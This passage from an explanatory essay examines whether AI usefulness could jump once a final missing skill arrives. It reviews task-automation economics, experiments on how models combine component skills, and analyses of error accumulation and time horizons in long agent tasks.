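One reader of Imas's article drew a bleaker conclusion from the model. Firms might invest little in automating a job with twenty tasks until other firms had automated nineteen of them, then automate the last task and eliminate the job overnight, even though its workers had seemed more valuable than ever. Imas does argue that a firm gains more from automating a job's final task, because it then saves the whole wage. But the focus mechanism also gives firms a reason to automate some tasks early, so the long wait is not inevitable. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*,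 also expects lumpy adoption, and adds that wage effects become harder to predict once full automation is credible.

### Chains of AI steps

Checking AI's work takes time, but one check can cover several steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as an ordered sequence of necessary steps. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps as one chain, passing its work from each step to the next, while the data scientist checks only the report.

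When steps form a chain, it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose a request to an AI system takes an hour, including the check, however many steps it covers. Suppose also that the system gets each step right 90% of the time, and that the data scientist repeats the whole request after a failure. Fetching the data by hand takes 30 minutes, while using AI for that step alone would take 67 minutes on average. But if AI already does the analysis and the report, giving it the data step too raises the expected time only from 74 minutes to 82. The extra step makes failure more likely but needs no separate check.

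The same arithmetic applies when AI is weak at only one step, the missing piece. Suppose each of the three steps takes two hours by hand, and AI succeeds 90% of the time at fetching data and drafting but only 10% of the time at analysis. The best plan is for the data scientist to do the analysis by hand and use AI separately for the other two steps, which takes 4.2 hours. If AI's success rate at analysis then rises to 90%, having AI do all three steps in a single chain takes 1.4 hours. The chain's success rate rises ninefold, but the work gets done only three times faster, because the data scientist had already been making up for much of AI's weakness at analysis by doing that step.

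Most of that gain also comes before AI is good at analysis. Improvement has no effect until AI's success rate reaches about 29%, because the old plan is still better. After that, the gains are quick but gradual. At 50%, the chain takes 2.5 hours and already provides about 60% of the total saving. These figures assume that the data scientist notices every failure. Undetected errors would make long chains much less attractive.

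Demirer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their general model. Better AI may bring little benefit until it reaches a threshold at which firms reorganise the work, and then job designs and the demand for labour can change abruptly. The effect also depends on whether the steps suited to AI follow one another. A lecturer can give AI a block of preparation and check the slides once, while a tutor keeps switching between preparing material and responding to a student.

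Tests of the theory combined a database of occupational tasks with ratings of which tasks AI could help with and records of how people used Anthropic's models. The steps AI did tended to be next to one another. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do the step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring ones. Occupations used AI for fewer of their suitable steps when those steps were scattered. These patterns fit the theory, but a GPT model supplied the order of the steps, and neighbouring steps may also share features that make them easy for AI. The tests do not show that any firm's productivity jumped at a threshold.

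Workers have another reason to keep related tasks together when doing some makes them better at the rest, a case the economist Philip Trammell considers in *Workflows and Automation*. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little, because workers keep doing some of them for practice. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because nobody needs the practice after that.

None of these mechanisms makes a firm's costs fall suddenly if AI improves smoothly and the firm can reorganise freely. When the firm switches, the old and new arrangements cost the same, since otherwise it would have switched earlier. Jones and Tonetti prove a similar result for the whole economy. When machines improve smoothly, automating a task does not itself raise productivity, and the gain comes later as the machine continues to improve. The models can explain why jobs might change abruptly, but a sudden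 rise in value still requires a sudden change in some underlying ability or price. For costs to fall suddenly, a machine must leap well past the point where it becomes worth using.

### How far the assumptions hold

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But firms also change which tasks a job includes. Gans gives the example of a hospital that automates image reading and then combines the radiologist's remaining work with supervision of the AI model, or splits the two between specialists. A firm may also be able to redesign a job to remove a task that machines can't yet do. New tasks can also create new bottlenecks. Kremer found that more skilled workers take on products with more tasks, and employers may likewise give better AI systems longer and more complicated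 work. An AI system that gains the last skill it needs for a current job may therefore still lack skills that the job later requires.

The elasticities come from past economies, in which machines usually did one narrow task and people did the rest. They are also averages, and tasks inside a firm can depend on one another much more strongly than the average. In Demirer and colleagues' model of a single firm, every step is indispensable, so the elasticity between steps is zero. Yet when many different firms use AI in different ways, the economy as a whole can behave as if substitution were easier. We therefore can't infer from an elasticity of 0.3 for the United States how much a firm would gain from an accounting assistant with a better memory.

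Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are also sensitive to their assumptions. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. At σ = 0.3, they estimate that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 87% of later productivity growth in American business. The figure is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, meaning productivity would have fallen in the latter case. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but only 0.1 points faster if automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported.

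Investment could also stop one task from falling far behind. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve with data. In the model, when tasks are complements, firms put more capital into those with little data, and automation increases steadily. This suggests that a known bottleneck should attract money and effort, though money may not remove it if nobody knows how to build the missing ability.

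These models are hard to apply to the missing-piece argument mainly because they describe tasks, while the argument is about skills. A single task, such as preparing monthly accounts, may require reasoning, writing, tax knowledge and memory, and memory may be necessary for hundreds of other tasks. Spare workers can move to a bottleneck task, but an assistant's spare reasoning ability cannot simply be turned into memory. The models track how many tasks machines can do, and one new skill might change that number slightly or enormously.

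Suppose AI can do 60% of a firm's tasks without limit, σ is 0.5, and workers stay in their current tasks. Output is then 2.5 times its original level. If another 30% of tasks lack only long-term memory, supplying it raises output to 10 times the original level, a fourfold gain. If only 5% lack memory alone, and the others also need better judgement or vision, supplying memory raises output to just 2.9 times the original level. The economic models allow both outcomes. Which is more likely depends on how many of the remaining tasks lack only the same skill.

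## Training experiments on how component skills combine

Researchers can study how skills combine more directly when they choose the skills themselves. They pick a few simple skills, build tasks that require several at once, and measure a model's performance on both the individual skills and the combined tasks as it trains. Most of the models are small, and tasks such as drawing a blue triangle are much simpler than work such as preparing a client's accounts, but the researchers know which skills they built into each task.

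### Shape, colour and size

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators on pictures of a single circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small. The training pictures covered only four of the eight combinations of shape, color and size. The researchers then asked the generators for the other four, including a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two of these attributes.

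The generator learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the training data, but it made nearly everything red, the most common colour in the data, until about the tenth. It could draw some unfamiliar blue objects by about the 20th pass. Colour was the bottleneck for drawing small blue triangles, an ability that appeared quite suddenly around the 40th pass.

Okawa and colleagues explain the delay with a simple model. A task needs n skills, and at each time step the learner has a chance p of picking up each skill it still lacks. It learns the skills independently and never forgets one. The chance that it has all n skills by step t is:

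P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the chances are as follows.

| Step | One skill | Four skills | Eight skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

At step 20, the learner probably has any given skill but almost certainly can't do the eight-skill task, and by step 60 it probably can. Someone who checked only at those two points would see a dramatic change.

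Yet the eight-skill task rises more gradually than a single skill. A single skill gains five percentage points in the first step, while the eight-skill task never gains more than about two in a step. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 43 steps for one skill and 58 for eight. Needing more skills mainly lengthens the wait at the start, as the eight-skill task takes about 27 steps to reach 10%. That wait grows slowly, and each doubling of the number of skills beyond four adds only about 13 steps to the time the task takes to reach 50%.

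These figures are averages over many possible training runs. In any single run, the learner goes from lacking the full set to having it when it picks up the last skill, as the missing-piece argument describes. Learning all eight skills takes about 53 steps on average, and for about 20 of those steps only one skill is missing. The abruptness comes partly from the assumption that a skill is either present or absent. If the last skill improved gradually, performance on the task would too.

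### How scoring affects apparent jumps

In the image experiment, Okawa and colleagues used three classifiers to estimate the probabilities that the shape, the colour and the size were correct, then multiplied the three numbers to get the accuracy score. When they combined the same results additively, progress looked smooth, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from the scoring.

When the office assistant's memory rose by 0.8, the product of its four skills rose by 0.58 and their average by only 0.2, so the product reflected much more of the real improvement. The generator learned colour last, and that late improvement probably explains more of the sudden rise than multiplication does. Multiplication steepens the curve more when all the skills improve together.

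The product is also closer to what a user would care about. Someone who needs a small blue triangle can't use a small red one, even if two of its three properties are right.

All-or-nothing marking can produce a steep curve in the same way. Suppose each answer on a test is an eight-letter word, with no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each letter right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets only 6% of the words right. At 90% per letter it gets 43%, and at 99% it gets 92%. Marking each letter separately would show much steadier progress. Which score is better again depends on the use, since a misspelt password is worthless but a reader can usually understand a misspelt word.

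Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that a new ability can also seem to arrive quickly when each interval on a graph's horizontal axis represents a tenfold increase in model size or data. They write that performance on most tasks improves gradually as models grow, and they prefer the term "slow emergence".

### Larger models and larger combinations

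Arora and Goyal also offer a theory of how language models come to combine skills. They assume that understanding any passage requires a random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes on questions about the passage rise and fall with its excess error. Excess error is the part of a model's error in predicting text that a perfect model would avoid. In the measurements they use, excess error roughly halves when the model and its training data both grow tenfold.

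If the passages are joined in pairs, and a pair counts as a failure when the model makes a mistake on either passage, the failure rate for pairs is at most twice the rate for single passages. If scaling up has halved the rate for single passages, the larger model does at least as well on pairs as the smaller one did on single passages. Arora and Goyal extend this reasoning from passages to skills and conclude that each tenfold scaling doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. A model that was competent at single skills would handle pairs after one such scaling, sets of four after two, and sets of eight after three.

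This improvement is gradual and comes in steps, each of which requires a lot of computing. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, needs about a hundred times as much computing. The result is a lower bound, however, so real models could improve faster.

The theory also implies that models must combine skills in ways that did not appear in their training text. Ten thousand skills can form about 400 trillion different sets of four, far more than that text could cover. A model that can handle even a tenth of those sets has therefore learned something more general than a list of examples.

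The staircase is evidence against a general jump in the ability to combine skills, but it doesn't rule out a missing piece. The theory's guarantees don't cover every skill. In one of its examples, at least 80% of skills fail on no more than 16% of the passages that need them. The remaining skills could fail much more often, and one of them could be a bottleneck for a particular job. The theory also covers only skills that a model can learn from passages of text, and remembering last week's work may not be one of them.

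### The order in which models learn skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for dependence between skills in ordinary language models, whereas the quanta hypothesis treats skills as separate units whose contributions add up. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. They ran all 91 tasks on open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using copies saved at about 20 points in each model's training. They counted a task as having "emerged" when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison.

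Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with copying early and multi-step arithmetic late. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order), and the lowest was 0.64.

Composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their parts, but 22 of 76 cases (29%) were exceptions. In 19 of these, the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in the other three, before both. Those three all involved finding the first letter of a word or phrase.

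When a model appears to learn a combined task before either of its parts, this may be because of how the answers are scored. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, reanalysed the data that Liu and colleagues had released for four models. At one point in training, a model scored 81% when asked for a first letter in capitals but only 7% when asked for just the first letter. The simpler task had a stricter answer format, so a model can appear to lack a skill that it is already using.

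The choice of threshold also matters. When Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a fixed fraction of a model's own best score, the average correlation between models fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can pass such a threshold early without being good at the task. As Wang notes, Schaeffer and colleagues warned in 2023 that threshold-based results can depend on how a test measures performance.

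Wang then tested whether the common order comes from dependence between tasks. If it does, models should agree more about the order of a composite and its own parts than about the order of that composite and unrelated simple tasks. When Wang measured timing by the area under each learning curve, pairs of models agreed 91% of the time on a composite and its parts, and 86% of the time on a composite and unrelated tasks. When Wang used the moment of fastest improvement instead, the figures were 87% and 93%, the opposite of what dependence predicts. Some of the tasks were also not true composites. In six of the 20 that Wang examined, one of the operations changed nothing, as when a model had to take the first letter of a single letter.

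The order of emergence in such data may reflect the models, the dependence between tasks or the way researchers measure them, and Wang concludes that the released data are not enough to separate these causes. The original study is therefore good evidence that similar models learn simple tasks in a similar order, but much weaker evidence that they do so because one skill requires another.

Letter reversal looks more like a missing piece. It is a step in 14 of the 38 composites, and Liu and colleagues report that those composites usually stayed at zero throughout training, even though their other steps were often as simple as changing case. Many of them might have improved together if the models had learned letter reversal. But the study only observed existing training runs, so it can't show whether teaching letter reversal alone would have been enough.

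### Whether combining is a separate skill

A model may need more than the component skills to solve problems that combine them. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OMEGA* by training a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical skills. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Each training problem used one skill from a pair, and the test problems required both.

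The model improved greatly on the separate skills. On one kind of geometry problem, for example, its accuracy rose from 13% by nearly 70 percentage points. On combined problems it usually gained little, often about six points, and it gained nothing on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. By comparison, under the multiplicative rule, if accuracy on each of two skills rose from 20% to 70%, accuracy on tasks that needed both would rise from 4% to 49%.

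Some of the combined problems also seem to require more than their two named skills. One asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so practice at finding real roots would not reveal it. The model would have to extend a method for whole numbers to polynomials. Its failure could mean that it lacked a third skill rather than the ability to combine the two it had. How well skills combine evidently also depends on which skills they are. The best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced either skill with a similar one.

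In later experiments, reported in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single operations on stored data, such as inserting a number into a list or deleting one, and others on sequences of operations. Training on sequences generally improved performance on both kinds of task, while training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences.

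The difference was greatest for tasks that split into branches and later merged the results. Every model was nearly perfect at the single operations, but the ones trained only on those operations soon fell to almost zero on the full task as it got longer. Models trained on the full task did much better, although they also struggled with longer problems. Small errors that build up over many steps explain part of this. He and colleagues suggest that practice on separate operations may also fail to prepare a model for the intermediate results it has to work from partway through a sequence.

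Other studies found similar results. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), training on single functions raised accuracy on unfamiliar four-step chains by ten percentage points, to only 14.8%, and training on three-step chains helped much more. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

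These results help reconcile OMEGA with more optimistic findings. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones, but the models' training included combined examples. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a number puzzle in which the solver must reach a target using arithmetic. Their models learned to build solutions with unfamiliar structures, and mastered balanced structures before lopsided ones. So models can learn to combine skills, but they seem to need practice combining them, and some kinds of combination take longer to learn than others.

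A model may also need to learn which of its skills to use. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Models that had learned only to reason forwards, or only backwards, scored about 80% overall. A model that had learned both methods also scored about 80%, because it chose between them at random. With reinforcement learning on harder problems, that model learned when to use each method and reached at least 95%, while the others levelled off at about 60% and 50%.

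An accounting assistant with a new long-term memory could be in the same position. It might store every correction the director has made and still fail to look up the relevant one while drafting the accounts. The gain would then come later, when developers trained it on work that uses the memory. This could delay a jump without preventing one, since the model in the arithmetic experiment improved rapidly once that kind of training began.

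Adding a skill late can also fail and damage existing skills. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues chose training pictures that made the generator likely to confuse two properties, and it drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles. Further training on the kinds of picture it had lacked did not correct the confusion, and some of the new examples overwrote what the generator had already learned. The missing-piece argument assumes that adding the last skill leaves the others intact, which was not true here.

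### From small models to leading systems

Okawa and colleagues compare their generators to the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, and warn against applying the results directly to large models. The language models in these training experiments had at most about 30 billion parameters, many had fewer than 10 billion, and all were trained on a narrow set of exercises. Developers commonly train leading systems on whole coding tasks, so those systems may already have learned much of what the small models lacked.

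The results in *Composition-RL* only hint that larger models are better at combining skills. Without training on combined problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 40% of the three-part problems and the 14-billion-parameter model solved 70%. But the 30-billion-parameter model solved only 58%, so size was not the only factor.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, write that language models can solve superhuman tasks but are unreliable at combining familiar skills to solve new problems. They argue that a scaffold can do some of the combining. Their preferred scaffold keeps a long document outside the model's context window, and the model writes a program that sends short pieces to other copies of a model. After training on short tasks, this system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long. The model without a scaffold often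 scored higher on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones.

This suggests that developers can sometimes solve a combination problem without waiting for a better model. But many of the test tasks, such as labelling thousands of short questions one at a time, split neatly into similar pieces. Monthly accounts are harder to divide, because a decision about one invoice may change how the accountant should treat another.

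Real jobs also lack an agreed list of component skills. Even for tasks as simple as putting "running" in capitals, Liu and colleagues caution that the parts they designed may not match the units a model uses internally. The difficulty is greater for an accounting assistant, whose "memory" could include deciding what to store, retrieving it and noticing when it is out of date. Improving only one of these might leave the assistant almost as limited as before.

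## How small errors limit long tasks

An AI system can have every skill a job requires and still fail because of one slip. Preparing a client's monthly accounts may take hundreds of steps, such as opening a file, copying a figure or matching an invoice to a payment. If a single wrong figure spoils the accounts, the system has to get every step right. Under the multiplicative rule, reliability counts again at every step, while a task may need some other skills only once. Reliable planning and execution is therefore another candidate for the missing piece.

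### Step accuracy and task length

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of one another, and it never repairs one. Its chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. The longest task it can complete with a success rate of s is the value of t at which pᵗ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so the agent's horizon H, measured in steps, is:

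H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. If users need a higher success rate, the same agent can handle only much shorter tasks.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
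| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When accuracy is high, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same gain in accuracy therefore lengthens the horizon much more when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 51% adds almost nothing, while going from 98% to 99% raises the horizon from 34 steps to 69. A single-step test would show the same one-point gain in both cases. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slow even while the length of tasks models can complete grows exponentially.

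The formula magnifies gains in accuracy, but it doesn't turn steady gains into a jump. Suppose an agent's error rate starts at 4% and halves every seven months. Its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 2% to 13%, 37%, 61% and then 78% over a little more than two years. That is fast, but an employer who tested the agent regularly would see it coming. The success rate jumps only if accuracy does. If an update cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1% at once, the horizon would grow tenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress on the same trend.

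Progress looks more explosive if the error rate falls by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed proportion. If an agent's error rate started at 10% and fell by one percentage point a year, its horizon would grow from 7 steps to 69 in nine years and become infinite in the tenth. As with the last tasks in the economic models, this happens only if the final errors are as easy to remove as the earlier ones.

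### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate bad planning from slips in carrying out a good plan. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words and dictionary gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so any mistakes would be in execution.

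The first models tested had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet by the 15th turn, even the best had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until the 69th turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

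Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. This might have happened because the conversation grew longer, or because the models' earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record was correct, so length alone was not much of a problem for them. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. One possible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text with many errors is likely to contain more.

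The effect disappeared in models trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Written reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, could not add even four numbers in one turn when it answered directly, but its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. The table gives the results for four other reasoning models and the error rates those results would imply if accuracy were constant.

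| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 |

GPT-5's horizon was 18 times as long as Gemini's, although their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Adding written reasoning multiplied the number of steps DeepSeek's model could do in this experiment by more than 25, so it looks like a missing piece. But direct-answer models also improved a lot when users asked them to write out their steps, so a simple prompt had already provided part of the gain. A short computer program could also do the whole task without errors. Direct answering has also improved since then. *Estimating GPT 6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, answering without written reasoning, scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 tests,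 while GPT-5.5 did so on four.

### Agents that choose their own steps

An agent usually has to decide what to do next as well as do it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on following a chain of locations. The agent had to inspect each location to find the next, so it could not plan the route in advance. Seven models succeeded every time when the chain had two steps. At 16 steps, none succeeded more than a third of the time.

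If the error rate per step were constant, doubling the length of the chain would square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps, so it should have succeeded about 75% of the time at 16, but it managed only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, when a constant rate would give 45%. Every score is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

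On Mittal's other tasks, which included keeping track of account balances, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after a first error. Some of the decline may be one mistake carrying forward, because a wrong balance at one step also makes later balances wrong. Formatting errors were another cause. In 21% of all runs, the agent wrote at least one response that the software could not read as a valid action.

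Mittal also found that giving agents a shortened history made their success fall faster as tasks got longer, but Sinha and colleagues found that models did better when they could see only the most recent turns. The difference probably comes from what each task required. A model adding numbers needs only the latest total, so deleting old turns removes its old mistakes and little that it needs, while an accounting assistant may still need a decision it made 50 steps earlier.

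The models Mittal tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or already old when the study appeared in September 2026. The results show that errors can accumulate faster than the simple formula predicts, but they are a poor guide to how long current agents can work before failing.

### Time horizons and hazard rates

Ordinary work isn't divided into equal steps, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length in human working time instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents mostly software tasks and records or estimates how long skilled people need for them. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, however long the agent takes.

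In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for how success falls as tasks get longer. Each agent may have a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of a fatal error in the next minute of human-equivalent work is the same throughout a task. Its chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, with the time horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

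This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is only about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, as METR originally found, agents would reach any given task length at 99% reliability about four years after reaching it at 50%, giving an employer who needed 99% reliability a long warning.

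The measured ratios were lower than a third. Ord noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, and considered this within the margin of error. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of less than a fifth.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival explanation that doesn't require a chain of steps. On this account, agents fail at long tasks because those tasks are harder, and not necessarily because there are more chances to make a mistake. The paper treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds at a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet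 well.

Hamilton (2026) tried a curve that allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

λ (lambda) sets the time scale, and κ (kappa) determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, rises when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

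In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the idea of a constant rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal far from the 50% point. The table compares three values of κ for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
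| 0.6 (typical agent, according to Ord) | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (human) | 34 minutes | half a second | 31% |

The human result in the third column is absurd, since people can do tasks much longer than half a second with 99% reliability. This is a reason not to extend the curve so far. METR's own type of curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord reports that it gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

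Hamilton's result seemed to reveal that models are weak at error recovery. This could be the missing piece if a falling hazard shows that people notice and repair their mistakes, and if models do this less well however large they become. But Hamilton warned that the data were limited, especially for weak models that failed almost immediately.

### Running the same task twice

The hazard curve can also fall when agents never recover from errors. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 10% chance of failure each hour and the other half a constant 50% chance. Overall, 30% of attempts fail in the first hour. By the sixth hour, most of the surviving attempts are at easy tasks, so only 12% of them fail. The average hazard has fallen by more than half, although it stayed constant in every task. Ord warned of this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

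Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like those METR and Hamilton fitted cannot rule this out, however much data they include. A curve based on one run per task cannot separate how the hazard changes during a task from how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The same curve could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks can show whether its failures are random or come from some tasks being harder than others. If an agent succeeds half the time at tasks of a certain length, and those tasks are equally difficult, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed half the time. More agreement between runs therefore means that the tasks differ more in difficulty.

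Zhao uses this to test whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two successes at a task of one length are as likely as one success at a task twice as long. In the example above, both chances are 27% for lengths of three and six hours. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, the single run with the same chance of success is more than twice as long, because the extra hours are relatively safe, and if the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long.

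Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. The factor was not clearly above two in any of the main analyses, so there was no good evidence that hazards fall. When Zhao used pairs of runs started at different times, the factor was clearly below two for the five leading models in the older release (about 1.2 for GPT-5) and for three of the five models that could be tested this way in the newer one. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, rather than those with estimated times, the factor was not clearly below two for any of the ten leading models.

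These results rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

- Separate runs of a task are independent. If a shared fault made runs fail together, hazards would seem to rise more than they do.
- The mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the tasks that METR ran repeatedly do not distort it.
- The single-run curve has the general shape that METR uses.
- A six-hour task behaves like a three-hour task that continues for another three hours.

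The last assumption is especially doubtful. If it is false, a factor below two could simply mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives reason to suspect that the relationship is uneven. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it increased steadily outside that range. A small improvement in ability could therefore extend an agent's time horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, while extending it from 30 minutes to five hours would take a much larger improvement.

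Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's repeated runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Many failures therefore seem to come from something about the particular task rather than bad luck. This gives the missing-piece argument some support, because an agent that always fails at a task may lack an ability the task requires. But the finding does not show that different tasks require the same missing ability.

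Sinha and colleagues' experiment avoids some of these problems because it follows the same task as it gets longer. The error rate rose in models that answered directly, but reasoning removed the part of the increase caused by earlier mistakes. It is still unclear whether the best current agents become more or less likely to fail at each step as they work, and estimates of how long they can work at very high reliability are also unsettled.

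### Catching and repairing errors

The simple formula assumes that every error is fatal. Suppose instead that an agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any harm. Its effective error rate per step becomes:

effective error rate = (1 − p) × (1 − c)

If the agent is 99% accurate at each step and catches nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. Making a tenth as many errors would have the same effect. An agent that suddenly learned to catch its errors this well would show a real jump in its horizon, even though it made mistakes as often as before.

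Outside checks can provide much of the benefit of higher accuracy before the agent itself improves. At 99% accuracy, an agent has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without an error. If someone checks only the finished work and has the agent start again after each failure, a correct result takes about 273 steps on average. If a perfect check follows every ten steps and the agent repeats only the faulty block, the average falls to about 111 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9% would then save only about ten more steps.

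Checks are less dependable in practice. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total at each turn, some improved at first but then ran out of space for text because checking made every answer longer. Others made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Some errors also cause harm before anyone can correct them, as when an accounting assistant pays the wrong supplier.

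Checking also requires a person or program that can tell good work from bad. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that AI models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic checking is therefore likely to extend agents' horizons most in fields such as coding, where a program can run the work and test whether it succeeds.

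### The latest time horizons

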